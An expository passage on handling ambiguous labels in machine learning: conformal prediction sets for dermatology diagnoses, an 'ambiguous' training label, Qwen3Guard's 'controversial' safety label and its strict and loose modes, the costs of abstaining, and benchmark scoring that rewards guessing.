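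The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it may not hold for the ambiguous ones. Suppose people agree on 80% of photographs and split 60 to 40 on the rest, and a network always gives 97% to the most popular label. The developer calibrates with one random person's answer per photograph. Only 8% of those answers are minority labels, so with α = 10% the threshold stays at 0.97 and every set has one label. The sets contain a random person's answer 92% of the time overall, which meets the 90% guarantee, but only 60% of the time on the divided photographs. With α = 5%, the threshold drops to 0.03 and every photograph gets both labels, even the clear ones. Conformal prediction can't separate clear photographs from divided ones if the network's confidence doesn't.

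A set can also be empty. If the threshold is 90%, a picture scored 60% cat and 40% dog gets no label. This can happen when the classifier is right more often than the guarantee requires.

### Skin conditions that doctors disagree about

If a developer calibrates the sets on majority-vote labels, the guarantee covers only the label that won the vote. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured the consequences using photographs of skin conditions. The test data had 1,949 cases and 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered plausible for each case. The researchers gave full weight to a doctor's first choice, half to the second, a third to the third and so on, then rescaled the totals to sum to one.

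They first calibrated the sets to include the condition with the highest total in 73% of cases. The sets met this target, but on average they contained only 62% of the doctors' total weight. (The paper's abstract gives a target of 72% and an average shortfall of 10%.) One set left out melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that the doctors had included.

Their remedy is to calibrate the same procedure on different labels. For each calibration case, they draw ten labels at random according to the doctors' weights, so a condition with 30% of the weight appears about three times. Sets calibrated on these labels reached the 73% target for the doctors' opinions, but their average size grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

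The proven guarantee is also weaker when each case contributes several labels. With one random label per case, coverage of 1 − α is still guaranteed. With ten, Stutz and colleagues can prove only 1 − 2α, which is 46% for a target of 73%, although the measured coverage stayed close to the target. Using more labels makes the result depend less on which ones happen to be drawn. A second version has a guarantee close to the original target but requires splitting the calibration data again.

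Like a 50/50 soft label, the set "cat or dog" can mean one unclear animal or a picture of both. Stutz and colleagues tested such sets on images of up to two overlaid digits. The sets reached their 90% target, but in one example the set contained only one of the two digits. This can happen because the method guarantees the average share of correct labels covered across pictures, not the share in each picture.

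### A third label during training

Some projects let labellers mark an example as ambiguous. Otani, Otsubo and colleagues (2020), in *Binary classification with ambiguous training data*, use such labels to train a classifier that will later give only two answers. During training, the classifier may also decline, and the costs depend on the label:

| Training label | Answer "cat" | Decline | Answer "dog" |
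|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | c | 1 |
| Ambiguous | d | 0 | d |
| Dog | 1 | c | 0 |

Suppose that c is 0.2 and d is 0.5, and that for one kind of photograph 60% of the labels are "cat", 30% "ambiguous" and 10% "dog". The average loss is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 for answering "cat" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for declining, so declining is better. If the developer had discarded the "ambiguous" labels, 86% of the rest would have been "cat", and the classifier would have answered under Chow's rule.

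After training, Otani and colleagues discard the part of the model that declines and keep the part that chooses between the two categories. The ambiguous examples therefore affect where the boundary lies, but the final model always chooses one of the two categories. They report that this improved accuracy. They also show that a simpler method is essentially a special case of theirs. The simpler method relabels each ambiguous example at random as positive or negative, which again preserves information about doubt, and then trains an ordinary classifier that can decline.

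### "Controversial" requests

Other classifiers show the middle label to users. Companies use safety classifiers to check what people ask a language model and what it replies. Most of these classifiers answer "safe" or "unsafe", although companies disagree about what counts as unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), from Alibaba's language-model team, describes a classifier with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application.

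The training data, over 1.19 million examples, contained few such cases, so Qwen created the label with models. The team divided the data into two halves and trained a strict and a loose model on each half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen. Where the strict and loose models disagreed, the example became "controversial". A larger model then helped to correct errors in the labels. (The report contradicts itself about the proportions. It observes that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then describes the strict models as the ones with extra safe examples.)

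The label therefore marks inputs that lie between the decision boundaries of two models. Companies may well disagree about many of these inputs, but the procedure doesn't measure their disagreement. It would also miss a request that people disagree about if both models confidently gave it the same label.

A user can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The choice made a large difference to the F1 scores of the eight-billion-parameter version on requests in English, shown here out of 100:

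| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven test sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The first two collections evidently use a different definition from Aegis, and the third label lets one model follow either definition fairly well. Qwen's reported average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each collection. With either mode fixed in advance, the average is slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older classifier with two labels. The 90.0 is a fair figure for a company that knows its own policy and can test which mode fits it, but the improvement comes from choosing the mode.

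### Two boundaries in place of one

A classifier with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" has one boundary, and adding "controversial" between them makes two. If requests are spread evenly along a scale of harm from 0 to 100, and people hesitate within 5 points of any boundary, the number of close cases doubles. People hesitate over 10% of requests with a single boundary at 50, and over 20% with boundaries at 35 and 65. Each mistake is less serious, because it usually confuses neighbouring labels, but there are more close cases to argue about. The labellers of the Mount Fuji pictures had this difficulty with four ordered classes, and a fourth safety label would add another boundary.

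Otani and colleagues created similar boundaries when they turned a house-price dataset into a test. They labelled districts with an average price above 23 positive, those below 19 negative and the rest ambiguous. A district at 22.9 is therefore ambiguous and one at 23.1 is positive, although their prices barely differ. A network trained on such hard labels can become as overconfident at the two new boundaries as it would have been at the old one.

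Majority voting can also remove the middle label. If 45% of people label a request safe, 45% unsafe and 10% controversial, "controversial" comes last, even though the request is controversial in the ordinary sense. Whether a request is controversial depends on how a group judges it, so a single labeller can only guess. Keeping the individual votes would record the disagreement without a third label.

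### The case for forcing an answer

Some decisions have only two outcomes. A website either shows a comment or hides it, so if the classifier declines, a person or a default rule must decide. If the website hides declined comments until someone has read them, declining has the same effect for several hours as labelling the comment "toxic". The developer should then compare using the classifier's best guess with hiding every declined comment.

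Declining also creates work for people. If a website receives 100,000 comments a day and its classifier declines 5% of them, people must read 5,000 a day, which takes about 83 hours at one minute each. The cost c also rises with the number of declined cases, because each additional case makes the others wait longer.

Chow's rule also assumes that a review, at cost c, will establish the right label. This is reasonable for a blurred photograph if the reviewer can examine the animal itself. But if 60% of people label a borderline case "cat" and 40% choose the other label, a single reviewer is just another labeller. A randomly chosen reviewer would disagree with a second person 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), whereas always answering "cat" would disagree with that person only 40% of the time, so the review costs money and reduces agreement. It is worthwhile only if the reviewer has better evidence,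 the authority to settle the question, or another option, such as asking the author what a comment meant.

The option to decline can also let classifiers and labellers avoid hard cases. A classifier can reach a selective accuracy near 100% by answering only the easiest inputs, so the figure means little without the coverage, the share of inputs it answered. Labellers paid per item also have a reason to click "ambiguous" instead of thinking. When Singh, Pathak and colleagues defined "neither" for language models, the models gave that label to more of the stories that deserved it, but made more mistakes on the others.

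Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could deliberately decline cases from people it would rather not serve and present this as caution. Even without that intention, a classifier may decline more often for some groups than for others. Rabanser and Papernot recommend that developers report the parts of the gap separately for different groups and document what happens to declined cases.

### Tests that reward guessing

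Many tests of language models force an answer through their scoring. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Under Chow's rule, this means declining is penalized as much as an error, so c is 1 and the confidence threshold is zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that declining is never the best strategy when answers are graded only as right or wrong. Of the leaderboard evaluations it reviews, only WildBench gives any credit for declining, and that credit is minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about guessing and lists eight widely cited tests that grade this way, including GPQA and SWE-bench. Both papers describe an incentive to guess, but how strongly it affects a particular model depends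 on how its developers use the scores in training and in choosing which version to release.

The incentive is especially unhelpful for ambiguous questions. If 60% of people label a photograph "cat" and the answer key contains only that label, a model that answers "cat" gets full marks, while one that answers "people would disagree about this" scores zero.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 4. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. This is the same threshold as Chow's rule with c = 0.2. But if the answer key still records only majority votes, a model can learn to predict which label wins a 60/40 split, and confident answers will again score well.
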